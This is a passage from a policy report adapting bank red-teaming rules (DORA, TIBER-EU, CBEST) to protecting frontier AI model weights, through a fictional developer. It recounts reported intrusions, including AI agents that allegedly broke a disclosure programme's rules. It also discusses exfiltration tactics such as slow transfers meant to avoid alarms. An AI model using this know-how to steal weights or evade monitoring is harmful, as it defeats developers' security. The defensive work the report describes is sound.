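DORA lets some firms use their own employees as the red team if the authority approves, but not the significant banks that the ECB supervises. Firms that use internal testers must still hire external ones for every third test, and the Commission counts a mixed team as internal. A firm that tests once every three years might therefore face a fully external red team only once in nine years. The threat intelligence provider must always be external.

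An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group for the past 12 months. The firm must also make sure that assigning them to the test doesn't weaken its ordinary defences.

The Commission's regulation lets a firm hire the same outside testing company every time. The testers then don't have to learn the business again, but they may keep trying the attack routes they already know.

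Some AI developers have the staff to test themselves. Mitch and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft have in-house red teams for their overall security, while newer companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI appear in some cases to hire outsiders to test their networks. The advantage of an in-house team is that nobody new learns how to reach the weights. But at Larkfield, which has 40 security staff, in-house testers would be attacking systems that their friends built and defend, and would probably share their colleagues' mistaken beliefs about where the copies of the weights are.

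Switching to a new testing company brings in fresh ideas and testers who have less of a relationship to protect, but each switch adds another group of people who know how to break into the developer's systems. AI developers might reasonably compromise by changing the lead company after every second test and letting a few internal testers join the outside team without replacing it.

### Paying for your own examination

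The tested bank chooses its testers, pays them and may hire them again. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, CBEST requires each side to report the other for manipulating the test or its results. The bank must report a provider to CREST, which investigates, and the provider must report a bank to the regulator. The Bank of England's examples of manipulation include tampering with the final reports and unduly pressuring a provider to present a positive outcome.

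The provider has more to lose by reporting than the bank does, but the regulators have a second check. Their standard contract clauses require the bank to hand over, on request, all the draft and final documents the providers produced. A supervisor can therefore see whether a finding was changed from "critical" in the first draft to "moderate" in the last. This check works only if the testers wrote the criticism down.

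Testers who hope to sell the repairs can also have a reason to exaggerate the problems they find. The Commission bars the intelligence provider's assigned staff from simultaneously doing defensive work for the bank, or any other work that may create a conflict of interest. Because the rule covers only simultaneous work, the same company could have installed the bank's monitoring last year or could be planning to bid for the contract next year.

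The conflict of interest would be greater in testing AI developers than in testing banks because there are far fewer potential clients. If a specialist testing company earns its income equally from five developers and offends one, it loses a fifth of its revenue, and the other four will probably hear why.

The authority does not assign the testers in any of the bank schemes, but this would be worth trying with AI developers. The authority could keep a list of approved companies and pick one for each test. Larkfield would still pay, and could reject one company if it gave a security reason. The authority could also bar the chosen company from selling Larkfield anything else for two years. The testers would still want the industry's goodwill, but they would no longer depend on Larkfield to choose them again.

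### The case for government red teams

Even a better-qualified and more independent commercial team would lack a top-tier state's time, staff and secret methods. Mitch and colleagues, writing for RAND, argue that US government red teams could supply some of these.

The first advantage is access to classified intelligence. The US Department of Defense's Cyber Assessment Program works with intelligence agencies to build classified reporting into its simulated attacks. The testers can therefore copy what Chinese or Russian intelligence services do now, including methods that no commercial provider has read about, without exposing the sources.

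Government teams can also run longer tests than commercial providers. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, ran an eight-month assessment of a federal agency and spent nearly 200 days testing its defences. The team imitated a sophisticated state attacker, compromised the network and identified possible paths to other systems. RAND reviewed the websites of several commercial providers and found that their tests typically last two or three months.

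Some government testers have also worked on the isolated networks that hold classified information, which may be the closest thing to a well-protected store of model weights. Since at least 2022, Defense Department red teams have worked with national laboratories and universities on ways to assess AI systems. An agency that tested several developers could also publish the weaknesses they shared, if the developers agreed. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA did something similar in 2023, when they drew on many tests to warn large organisations about common security mistakes.

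The CISA test shows that a government can sustain a long campaign, but not that the campaign would match a state's best effort. Eight people working full-time for eight months would put in about 280 person-weeks, and RAND's top-priority state operation would be about 370 times larger. An agency may also refuse to use its most valuable secret flaws in a test, because an alert blue team could capture the attack and learn how it worked. Government testers would therefore probably be more useful for showing how states behave once inside a network than for showing every way they could get in.

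### Shortages and reluctance

Government red teams already had more work than they could easily handle. Mitch and colleagues describe chronic trouble hiring and keeping staff, and high demand within the Defense Department. Government efficiency reviews then reduced CISA's red team in early 2025. In a news report cited by RAND, a CISA tester said that a team of 100 had lost its work after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled a contract.

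That account is well over a year old, and the teams may have grown or shrunk since. The clearest evidence from late 2026 is a US official's statement that three federal agencies recently hired Cathedral, a security startup founded by former DOGE staff, for cybersecurity work. So the government is buying some outside expertise, but this doesn't show how many testers it employs. An authority that wanted to send government teams into AI developers should first find out whether enough of them exist.

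Developers may not want to let the testers in. RAND expects developers to worry about their intellectual property, their duty to protect customers' data, and disruption during the test. They may also fear that any weakness the testers find will lead to more government scrutiny.

Relations between developers and the government can make this worse. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon put Anthropic on a list of companies banned from federal systems, after the company refused to allow its technology to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Such a company would have good reason to ask who else in the government would see the details of its defences.

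RAND suggests that the government and the developer first agree on the scope of the test and on who may see the findings. They could then begin with an open exercise in which government testers work alongside the developer's defenders, which would build trust but sacrifice secrecy. In the strictest of RAND's four approaches, the law would require developers to adopt security standards, and independent government penetration tests would help check that they had. In the voluntary approach, the government would simply offer these tests to developers that wanted them.

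A mixed arrangement may be more practical, though this is again an inference. A commercial team could carry out most of the attack, and two or three cleared government testers could join it for the steps where classified knowledge matters most. This would need far fewer government staff, and Larkfield could limit what they saw to the systems on the attack path.

### The testers as a target

Suppose a testing company with 60 employees has worked for three frontier developers. Its files might describe a working route to each developer's model weights. A foreign intelligence service could find it easier to break into that company than into any of its clients.

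The European rules address part of this danger. The control team must assess the risk of giving the providers sensitive information, and the testers must store the data they collect securely and dispose of it afterwards. But the testers can still remember what they learned after the files are deleted, and any attack route they found stays usable until somebody closes it.

The closest work on AI developers concerns people who evaluate models, not people who attack networks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped the security risks of giving such evaluators access, but did not cover access by government regulators. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

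Two of the risks they identify apply to almost any outsider. One is that an attacker steals the outsider's login. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of data. Because the companies had already given the chatbot access, the attackers didn't have to defeat each company's defences separately. The other is that the outsider's access stays open after the work has ended.

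Hurel and colleagues also describe how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Someone published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had approved the recipients but had not restricted what they could do with the files.

A red team can use a dummy file to show that it could have stolen a model's weights, so unlike some evaluators, it doesn't need to examine the real ones. The main thing to protect is therefore the information it gathers about how to reach the weights, including working passwords, the list of weak controls and the record of which alarms didn't go off.

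The RUSI paper bases its controls on established principles, such as giving people the least access they need, limiting how long it lasts and assuming that a breach will happen. Applied to Larkfield's red team, they might lead to these rules, which are inferences:

- The testers work on computers that Larkfield supplies, and the attack logs never leave them.
- Every account they receive expires on the last day of the test.
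- No tester works for two frontier developers in the same year.
- If the team finds a working route to the weights, Larkfield closes it at once, and the team simulates the route for the rest of the test.

The last rule matters because the normal timetable is slow. Under the EU rules, the blue team's report can arrive ten weeks after the attack ends, and the remediation plan is due eight weeks after the authority accepts both teams' reports. A bank might be able to tolerate a known weakness for four months, but an AI developer should not leave a known route to its best model open that long, especially when an outside company has a written record of it.

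Barring testers from using their own machines would slow their work, and a ban on working for two developers in one year would shrink an already small pool of testers. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar problem in model evaluations, where developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators then lack the information they need.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, an unsupervised test of a frontier developer became public. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The public accounts mostly come from a Washington Post article based on a draft of Cathedral's report.

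Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in software that Anthropic had bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and human resources. They didn't attack Anthropic's model, but they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find.

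Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives the fullest account of its reply, in Chinese. Anthropic said that the researchers had reached some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or model weights. It added that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the purchased tools. Cathedral's 12-hour figure may cover only the successful run, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

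Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it did and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible, and argues that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "we shut off their access the same day".

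Both companies have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He called the risk from connected outside software difficult for everybody, but said Anthropic could have managed it better.

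An agreed and overseen test would have left less to argue about.

| | Threat-led test of a bank | Cathedral's test of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A contract for one test of named systems | Standing rules for outside researchers |
| Target | Flags that the bank and the authority agreed on | Cathedral's own choice |
| Who could halt it | The control team, at any time | Anthropic, by cutting off access |
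| Record of events | Reports by both teams, which the authority can compare | Two conflicting accounts |
| Publicity | Testers may not disclose results without permission | A newspaper reviewed the draft report |

Cathedral's approach still has some advantages. Anthropic didn't choose the target or pay for a favourable report, and the public learned about a weakness that a confidential test would have disclosed only to the company and its supervisor.

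But the incident provides little evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights. In a threat-led test, the control team could have let the agents continue from the HR and IT systems to see whether they could get further in. Cathedral had no such agreement, so a responsible researcher in its position had to stop early, and outsiders can't tell whether the agents could have gone further.

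## Testing cloud providers and other suppliers

A bank can consent to a simulated attack on its own systems, but some of its critical functions run on machines that belong to a supplier. Suppose a bank runs its payment gateway in a cloud provider's data centre. The bank controls its own programs, accounts and settings there, while the provider controls the building, the machines, the software that divides each machine among customers, and the tools its administrators use. A hospital and an airline may be using the same machines, and neither has agreed to a simulated attack.

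A real attacker would have no reason to respect that boundary. Someone who took over the provider's administration tools might reach the payment gateway without defeating any of the bank's own defences. Banks also depend on suppliers for everyday reliability. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That figure is better evidence of how much banks rely on suppliers than of how often attackers get in through them.

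### What a customer can authorise

Cloud customers can often test their own part of the cloud, but on the provider's terms. Oracle, for example, lets customers hire outside testers, but only from its own list unless it agrees otherwise in writing. One reason it gives is that this helps testers share technical information with its cloud development and security teams. That is useful in an ordinary penetration test, but in a threat-led test those security teams may be part of the blue team. The customer would then need a separate agreement with someone at Oracle who could keep the test secret from them.

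In CBEST, the control team must arrange for suppliers to take part when the test requires it. The Bank of England wants the team to approach them early, and supplier staff who join the control team must follow the same secrecy rules as the tested bank's own staff. Supplementary guidance covers outsourcing and supplier scenarios. When a test crosses borders, the supplier's location and lead authority also help determine which foreign regulators to involve.

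The EU's DORA also requires a bank's contracts for critical functions to oblige the technology supplier to take part in the bank's threat-led tests and cooperate fully. The bank remains responsible for complying with DORA, so it can't use its supplier's refusal to excuse a gap. The European Commission allows supplier staff to belong to either the control team or the blue team, so the supplier may have to keep the test secret from its own defenders, as the bank does.

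But a contract between the bank and its supplier can't supply the hospital's consent.

### Pooled tests under DORA

DORA allows a pooled test when a supplier's participation in an ordinary test could reasonably be expected to harm its services to customers outside DORA's scope, or the confidentiality of their data. The bank and the supplier can then agree in writing that the supplier will hire an external red team itself. One designated bank directs the test, which counts as a threat-led test for every bank in the pool. The number of banks must suit the complexity of the services.

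This gives the hospital some protection, because the supplier knows where the hospital's data is and can write limits into the testers' contract. But it also lets the supplier choose the people who will attack it, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a bank hires its own testers. The Commission bans the threat intelligence provider's staff from doing defensive work during the test, which helps a little because the ban also covers work for the supplier.

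A supplier has good reason to agree to pooled testing, because a cloud provider with 40 large banks as customers might otherwise face 40 separate tests every three years, or more than one a month.

When a bank wants a pooled test, its authority contacts the authorities of the other banks, and together they assess whether the test is feasible. They choose the designated bank based on the services the supplier provides to each bank and the efficiency of the test. That bank's authority normally leads the test, while the other authorities can observe or assign their own test managers. At least one scenario must include the supplier's underlying systems.

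Each bank still assesses its own risks and, unless the lead authority decides otherwise, completes every step from the scope document to the remediation plan. The designated bank also assesses the risks of involving several firms, monitors the test and gives the lead authority the necessary documents. The ECB recommends keeping the number of parties low and including only firms that rely on the same systems. It also suggests that the firms' control teams settle their differences before meeting the authorities and providers.

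Neither DORA nor the Commission's regulation specifies how to divide the cost of testing or which findings about the supplier each bank may see. The supplier would presumably pay the testers it hires and recover the cost from the banks. The ECB lets the parties decide whether to submit separate documents for each firm or combined ones.

At the end of a pooled test, the lead authority gives each bank an attestation that names the other firms and suppliers involved, where relevant. Nobody has to publish it, so the public might not hear about the test.

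### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have also begun to oversee the largest suppliers directly. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets published their first list of critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. They started from financial firms' registers of their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 providers on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

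Designated companies face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, this work starts in 2026, with about 30 supervisors at the EU authorities. That is fewer than two per company, although national authorities also contribute staff to the inspection teams. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) say in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

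Under the UK's newer equivalent, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have jointly overseen the first four "critical third parties" since 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* lists them as units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that apply to financial firms.

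On 17 November 2026, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government expects the number to stay small. Oversight covers only specific systemic services that these companies provide.

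That limit matters for AI developers because storing a frontier model's weights isn't a service to the financial sector, even if the company storing them also runs a bank's payment system. The UK regime also selects suppliers whose failure or disruption could affect many financial firms at once. This focus on disruption, which it shares with the banks' definition of a critical function, is a poor fit for stolen weights. A financial regulator might have grounds to get involved if a bank's critical service depended on an AI model running in that cloud, but it would then be examining whether the model stayed available to the bank, not whether someone could copy it.

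### Who holds a developer's models

Frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Some cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models through their own services, and may run a copy of a model in accounts its developer can't enter. Contractors and evaluators usually need only to use a model, but some arrangements give them more access than that.

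The table sets out the position of Larkfield, the fictional developer, assuming it has also hired an outside company to evaluate its unreleased model. The starting points are inferences.

| Outside party | What it holds or can reach | What Larkfield can authorise by itself | Possible starting point for the red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | Training cluster, weight store, backup and some serving machines | Attacks within its own accounts, if Host A's policy allows them | A Host A administrator's login |
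| Host B | Serving machines with the released model's weights | The same, under Host B's policy | Control of one serving machine |
| Government customer | An older model on its own premises | Nothing on the customer's network | A discussion exercise, unless the customer agrees to more |
| Evaluation company | The unreleased model, for use only | Use of the evaluator's account on Larkfield's systems | An evaluator's login |

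No law like DORA requires Larkfield's suppliers to take part, so it would have to negotiate that duty into each contract. A frontier developer may spend enough on computing to insist on the clause, but it will have less bargaining power when computing is scarce. It should ask for the clause before it moves any weights to a host, because moving them out again would be slow and expensive.

### The Mythos Preview incident

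In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access through a contractor to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and, as The Next Web explains, withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Only a limited number of companies were supposed to test it.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked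 for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the contractor's role was only part of how the group gained access.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. The evidence about how the group got in is weaker, because the other outlets were repeating Bloomberg's account and Anthropic hadn't confirmed it. None of these reports suggests that anyone copied the model's weights.

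Anthropic can close an account that uses a model without authorisation, but it couldn't recall stolen weights. Unauthorised use can still do serious harm when a developer has restricted a model because it is dangerous. It could also let a rival distil a model that isn't on general sale.

Larkfield could test for this by adding "controlling who can use restricted models" to its list of critical functions. The red team would start with an evaluator's login, lent by the evaluation company. It would use the login from an unapproved computer, then share it among several testers in different cities. The testers would reach the first flag by sending the unreleased model a harmless message containing an agreed phrase. They would then try to get from the evaluator's environment into Larkfield's own network, with the dummy weight file as the second flag.

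The first part of this test would need only a few days of work, but Larkfield should let it run for at least two weeks to measure how long detection takes. The people in the forum had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks when the story broke.

### One cloud provider, three developers

No scheme provides for a pooled test of AI developers, so this example is inference. Suppose Host A also stores weights for two other fictional developers, Ambry and Tolland. If each of the three developers arranged its own 12-week test and spent half of it on Host A, the provider would face 18 weeks of nearly identical attacks. A pooled test could spend eight weeks on the shared systems and then six weeks on each developer's own systems. This would take 26 weeks of red team work instead of 36, and each developer would get 14 weeks of relevant testing instead of 12.

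The shared part of the test should cover only what all three developers rely on, such as Host A's administration tools, its backup service and the service that stores customers' encryption keys. Each developer places a dummy weight file in its own store, with its own code phrase. The red team starts with a Host A administrator's login and tries to read all three files. It also tries to use access to one developer's account to enter another's, which no test of a single developer could safely attempt.

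Other customers' systems are off limits to the red team. If the team finds a flaw that would expose every customer, it demonstrates the flaw on an empty account that Host A has set up for the purpose. Host A's representative on the control team can halt the attack at any time.

One team should attack the shared systems, and a different team should attack each of the three developers' own systems, so that no single group learns how to break into all three developers.

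**Lead developer.** Under the DORA model, one developer would direct the test and pass the necessary documents to the authority. Banks may be able to accept this, but Ambry would be unwise to let Larkfield read a description of its weight store. Larkfield could instead manage the timetable and the shared scope, while Ambry and Tolland sent anything about their own systems directly to the authority. The authority would then have to do more coordination than it does for banks.

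Secrecy would also be harder to keep. If each of the four companies had an independent 10% chance of leaking the test, the chance of at least one leak would be about 34%. Host A's defenders might warn all three developers as soon as they noticed an intruder, so Host A's representative would need to see any warning before it went out.

The shared team would write one report on Host A and a separate annex for each developer. Some invented examples show how the authority could divide the findings.

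| Finding | Who gets the full details | What the others learn |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator can restore any customer's backup onto a new machine | Host A and the authority | All three developers learn what an attacker could do and when Host A will fix it |
| Host A took nine days to notice the restored backups | Host A, all three developers and the authority | Nothing is held back |
| Ambry left a decryption key beside its encrypted weights | Ambry and the authority | Nothing |
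| Larkfield's key was stored outside Host A, so the stolen file was useless | Larkfield and the authority | The method, if Larkfield agrees to share it |

If the authority announced, without giving names, that two of the three developers had left keys exposed, the third would know that both of its rivals had. The authority should therefore describe the mistake and how to fix it without saying how many developers made it.

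### When the host is also a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to other AI developers while building models of their own. If Host A does too, its representative on the control team could learn where Larkfield keeps its weights, how large the unreleased model is, and perhaps when Larkfield plans to launch it, because the test would have to avoid that week.

Host A probably wouldn't steal the weights. If it were caught, it would lose cloud customers, and a host may also own part of the developer, as Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A leaked launch date is a more realistic worry, since a leak takes only one conversation and would be hard to prove. Host A could also use its technical knowledge to shape the test, by claiming that a weak administration tool was too dangerous to attack, and the developers might not know enough to argue.

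The choice of testers can make the conflict worse. Google owns Mandiant, a security company that sells both threat intelligence and red teaming. A developer that rented machines from Google and hired Mandiant would be paying Google, its host and competitor, to look for weaknesses in both companies' defences. The Commission's restrictions on testers with ties to the supplier's defenders might already rule out this arrangement in a bank test. An authority for AI developers could exclude any testing company that belongs to the host or to another developer.

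Host A's representatives should come from its cloud security staff and stay away from its model-building business for a year afterwards. Host A would have to give the authority written reasons for excluding any shared system. These rules would reduce the risk of a leak, but Larkfield would still be trusting people who work for a rival.

If the test shows that a Host A administrator can read the dummy file, the secrecy of Larkfield's weights depends on the honesty of Host A's staff. Storing the encryption key elsewhere would protect the stored copies, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some newer hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and is designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading it. The red team could load the dummy file onto such a machine and try to read it with the administrator's login.

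Host A should also enter the pool as a fourth developer if it keeps its own models on the same platform. It would place a dummy file in its own weight store, and the red team would try to reach that file from the same starting point. If the administrator's login opened the three customers' files but not Host A's, the authority would know that Host A had a better defence that it wasn't giving its competitors.

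## Purple teaming, remediation and supervisory follow-up

When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team that the intruders were testers. The closure phase that follows can last longer than the attack. The European Commission's deadlines for this phase add up to 18 weeks, excluding the time the authority takes to check the reports, while the minimum for the attack is 12 weeks.

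### From the red team's report to the remediation plan

The red team writes the first report, which it gives to the control team within four weeks of the end of the attack. The report rates how serious each weakness is, explains why the successful attacks worked, and recommends repairs in order of priority. The control team passes it to the blue team and the test managers.

The blue team's report is due ten weeks after the attack ends. The defenders list what they detected at each of the red team's steps and supply the log entries as evidence. They also comment on the red team's findings and explain the successful attacks.

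The EU rules require the two teams to replay the attack step by step and hold a purple teaming exercise within the same ten weeks. Purple teaming covers what the attack left untested. The teams might talk through a different attack around a table, or return to the live systems to finish a scenario that the testers couldn't complete. The ECB strongly recommends waiting until the blue team's report is largely complete, but if the blue team takes all ten weeks to write it, there is no time left for either exercise.

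At Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, the testers copied a two-terabyte dummy file out of the company without anyone noticing. Purple teaming could show how slowly a thief would have to work to stay hidden. The testers could send out pieces of the file at 50 gigabytes a day, then 20, then 10, while the blue team adjusted its alarms. If the alarms reliably caught anything faster than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using that route would need at least 200 days to take the whole file undetected. A thief who split the file among four accounts might need only 50. The exercise wouldn't show whether a tired analyst would follow up an alarm, because everyone taking part would know the test was coming.

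Once the authority has confirmed that both reports contain the required information, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a remediation plan.

CBEST moves faster and has no separate report by the blue team. Instead, the red team interviews the bank's security staff after the attack and scores how well they detected and responded to it. The Bank of England doesn't let the tested bank vet this assessment before the regulator receives it.

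| Step | EU rules | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | Draft generally within 2 weeks |
| Account of the defenders' performance | Blue team's report within 10 weeks | Red team's assessment within 2 weeks |
| Joint review | Replay and purple teaming within 10 weeks | Workshop with the regulator and both providers |
| Remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that the reports are complete | Draft after the workshop; final version agreed with the regulator |
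| Formal end | Attestation | Debrief with the providers, then supervision of the repairs |

An authority for AI developers could reasonably require both accounts of the defence, because the blue team knows its own logs best but also has the most reason to understate its failures.

### What an attestation certifies

DORA (European Union, 2022) gives the attestation the narrow purpose of confirming that a test met the requirements, so that authorities elsewhere can recognise the test instead of ordering their own.

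The attestation states the dates of the test, the functions in scope, the length of the attack in days and whether the bank used internal testers. It also lists the documents the authority examined. In the template from the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) attestation guidance, that list runs from the first planning papers to the remediation plan.

The authority issues the attestation once it has a plan for the repairs, so a bank can hold a valid attestation while many of the weaknesses that the testers found are still unfixed.

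Recognition of a test by other authorities matters most to banks that work in several countries. When an EU authority decides to test such a bank, it informs the authorities in the other member states concerned. They have 20 working days to ask to observe the test or to assign a test manager of their own. Observers receive the scope document, the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation. An authority that took no part can still recognise the test, and the ECB then expects the bank to share the summary, remediation plan and attestation.

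Larkfield operates in the United States, the UK and Ireland, so recognition could spare it two extra tests. But the American government might not want a list of weaknesses in a leading AI developer to circulate abroad, even among allies. If the government shared only the attestation, it would need more detail than a bank's, such as whether the red team reached the weights without help and when a retest confirmed the repair.

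### Why there is no pass mark

Neither the ECB nor the Bank of England gives threat-led penetration tests a pass or fail result. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments" and wants supervisors to keep that in mind when they follow up on the results.

A pass mark would also reward banks for making their tests easier. Suppose one bank keeps its oldest systems out of scope, hires a cautious red team and loses no flags. Another includes its worst systems, hires the best testers it can find and loses three flags. The second bank has learned more and may well be safer, but it would rank below the first in a league table.

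The supervisor can still act on what the testers find. Under the ECB's general framework, the authority that adopts TIBER-EU decides how far supervisors take part, and some authorities keep them out of the test. Supervisors are more closely involved at the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. The ECB's guide for those banks describes the test as both a learning experience and "an effective supervisory tool", and each bank's supervisory team assesses the results and the remediation plan.

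### Repairing a flaw and repairing its cause

For every finding, an EU remediation plan must describe the problem, its root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date and the people responsible. It must also cover the risk of leaving the problem unrepaired and any risk from the repair itself. Repair risk would matter to an AI developer because a hasty change to a cluster's network could crash a training run.

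Remediation should address the root cause because a bank can close a finding without becoming much safer. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place, so the same vulnerabilities recur. If testers find an administrator's password in a shared spreadsheet, the bank can delete the spreadsheet that afternoon, but staff will soon make another if they have no convenient and safe place to keep passwords.

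Two of Larkfield's findings show the difference.

| Finding | Quick repair | Likely cause | Lasting repair | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal document gave the location of the weights | Restrict that document | Nobody decides who may read about weight storage | Give all such documents one owner, who reviews their readers | A tester with an ordinary account can't find the location |
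| The dummy file left the company unnoticed | Add an alarm to the route that the testers used | The research cluster can connect to almost any internet address | Allow connections only to approved addresses | Testers fail to get a file out by that route and by two others |

The Bank of England advises firms to plan around reductions in risk as well as technical tasks, and to check that each repair works in practice. For Larkfield, "By March, detect any transfer above 10 gigabytes a day within an hour" is a better milestone than "Install new monitoring software by March", which it could meet and still miss the next transfer. Under CBEST, a bank should also look for similar problems in systems that the test didn't cover, and Larkfield should do the same with its serving machines.

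### When repairs slip

Under CBEST, the regulator tracks the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if the plan requires it. The bank sends updates and formally confirms when it has closed each action. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial supervisor, lists proof that a firm has resolved its vulnerabilities as part of the evidence expected under DORA's general testing rules.

Firms sometimes have to reopen findings they had closed, and the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Remediation Plan Template* (2024), written for CBEST's lighter sister scheme, has them identify these. It also covers compensating controls, which reduce a risk that the firm hasn't removed, and risk acceptances, which are decisions to tolerate a risk. A bank may sensibly accept a small risk of losing its own money, but an AI developer shouldn't have the same freedom to accept a known route to its model weights,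 because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

The ECB can end a test, order a repeat or refuse the attestation when a test breaks the rules, but these powers are little use against a bank that tests properly and then is slow to fix the weaknesses found. Its power to change how often a bank must test looks more useful, since the ECB could use it to bring the next test forward. In the UK, the regulator can request a CBEST test after an incident to check the repairs.

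A late repair is generally a matter for ordinary supervision. The Bank of England follows up a remediation plan much as it would any other regulatory initiative. A supervisor would presumably start by questioning the responsible executive and demanding a new date. It can back up these demands with its general powers to impose fines and restrict a bank's business. An authority for AI developers would have no such powers unless a law created them. Without them, it might only be able to respond to a missed deadline by sending another letter.

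### Who sees the findings

| Reader | What they normally see |
|---|---|
| Control team | Everything |
| Blue team | The red team's report, after the attack |
| Board | A plain-language summary |
| Test managers | Both teams' reports in the EU, without sensitive details if the managers prefer |
| Supervisor | In the EU, the summary and remediation plan; in CBEST, a redacted test report as well |
| Authorities in other countries | The summary, plan and attestation, if they observe or recognise the test |
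| Other firms | Anonymised themes from many tests |

In CBEST, the redactions include the commands the testers typed. Under the EU rules, the authority decides whether to ask the bank to remove sensitive information before sending a report. An authority might well want this, to avoid the risk of leaking the information itself.

The financial industry would like regulators to hold very little information from penetration tests. *A Framework for the Regulatory use of Penetration Testing* (2018), published by GFMA, a trade association for financial firms, warns that test results can give attackers "a clear roadmap to attack a firm". GFMA's *Penetration Testing Guidance for Regulators and Financial Firms* (2020) proposes that regulators receive summaries of the results and of the firm's response. The most detailed reports would always stay under the firm's control, and regulators could have reasonable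 access to sensitive material there.

The danger is real, since an authority with detailed files on 40 banks would be a better target than any one of them. But GFMA represents the firms being examined, and whoever writes a summary has a lot of freedom in how to describe a weakness. "Medium-risk access weakness in research systems" could describe a flaw that one administrator might exploit or one that 300 researchers might. An authority that sees only the summary can't tell whether the "medium" rating is fair.

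GFMA's idea of having officials read the details at the firm would remove much of this conflict. At Larkfield, technically trained officials could read the full report on the premises and take away only a list of open findings that doesn't describe the attack route. The red team could send the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file, so that officials could be sure they were reading what the testers wrote.

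The authority should read each developer's report in full but keep almost none of it. This would make it harder to consult an outside specialist or compare two developers' reports side by side, but that seems justified when a report describes a working route to a frontier model's weights.

### After a simulated theft of model weights

No bank scheme covers a simulated theft of model weights, so the steps below are inferences. The most urgent step is to find out whether a real thief has already used the same route, so Larkfield should search its logs for earlier transfers as soon as the testers succeed. If the logs go back only 90 days, Larkfield can't rule out a theft before then, and its remediation plan should include keeping logs for longer.

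Larkfield should then close the route and have the same testers try it again within about two weeks. This retest is quick and cheap because the testers know exactly what they did, but it proves only that one route is closed. A few months later, a different company should try to reach the dummy file by any route it can find. The Bank of England already encourages firms to change providers between CBEST tests, and says regulators will look more closely at firms that don't.

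A remediation plan with deadlines and a retest may not be enough if the model weights stay exposed in the meantime. The authority could base any temporary limit on what the testers achieved.

| Result | Limit until a retest confirms the repair |
|---|---|
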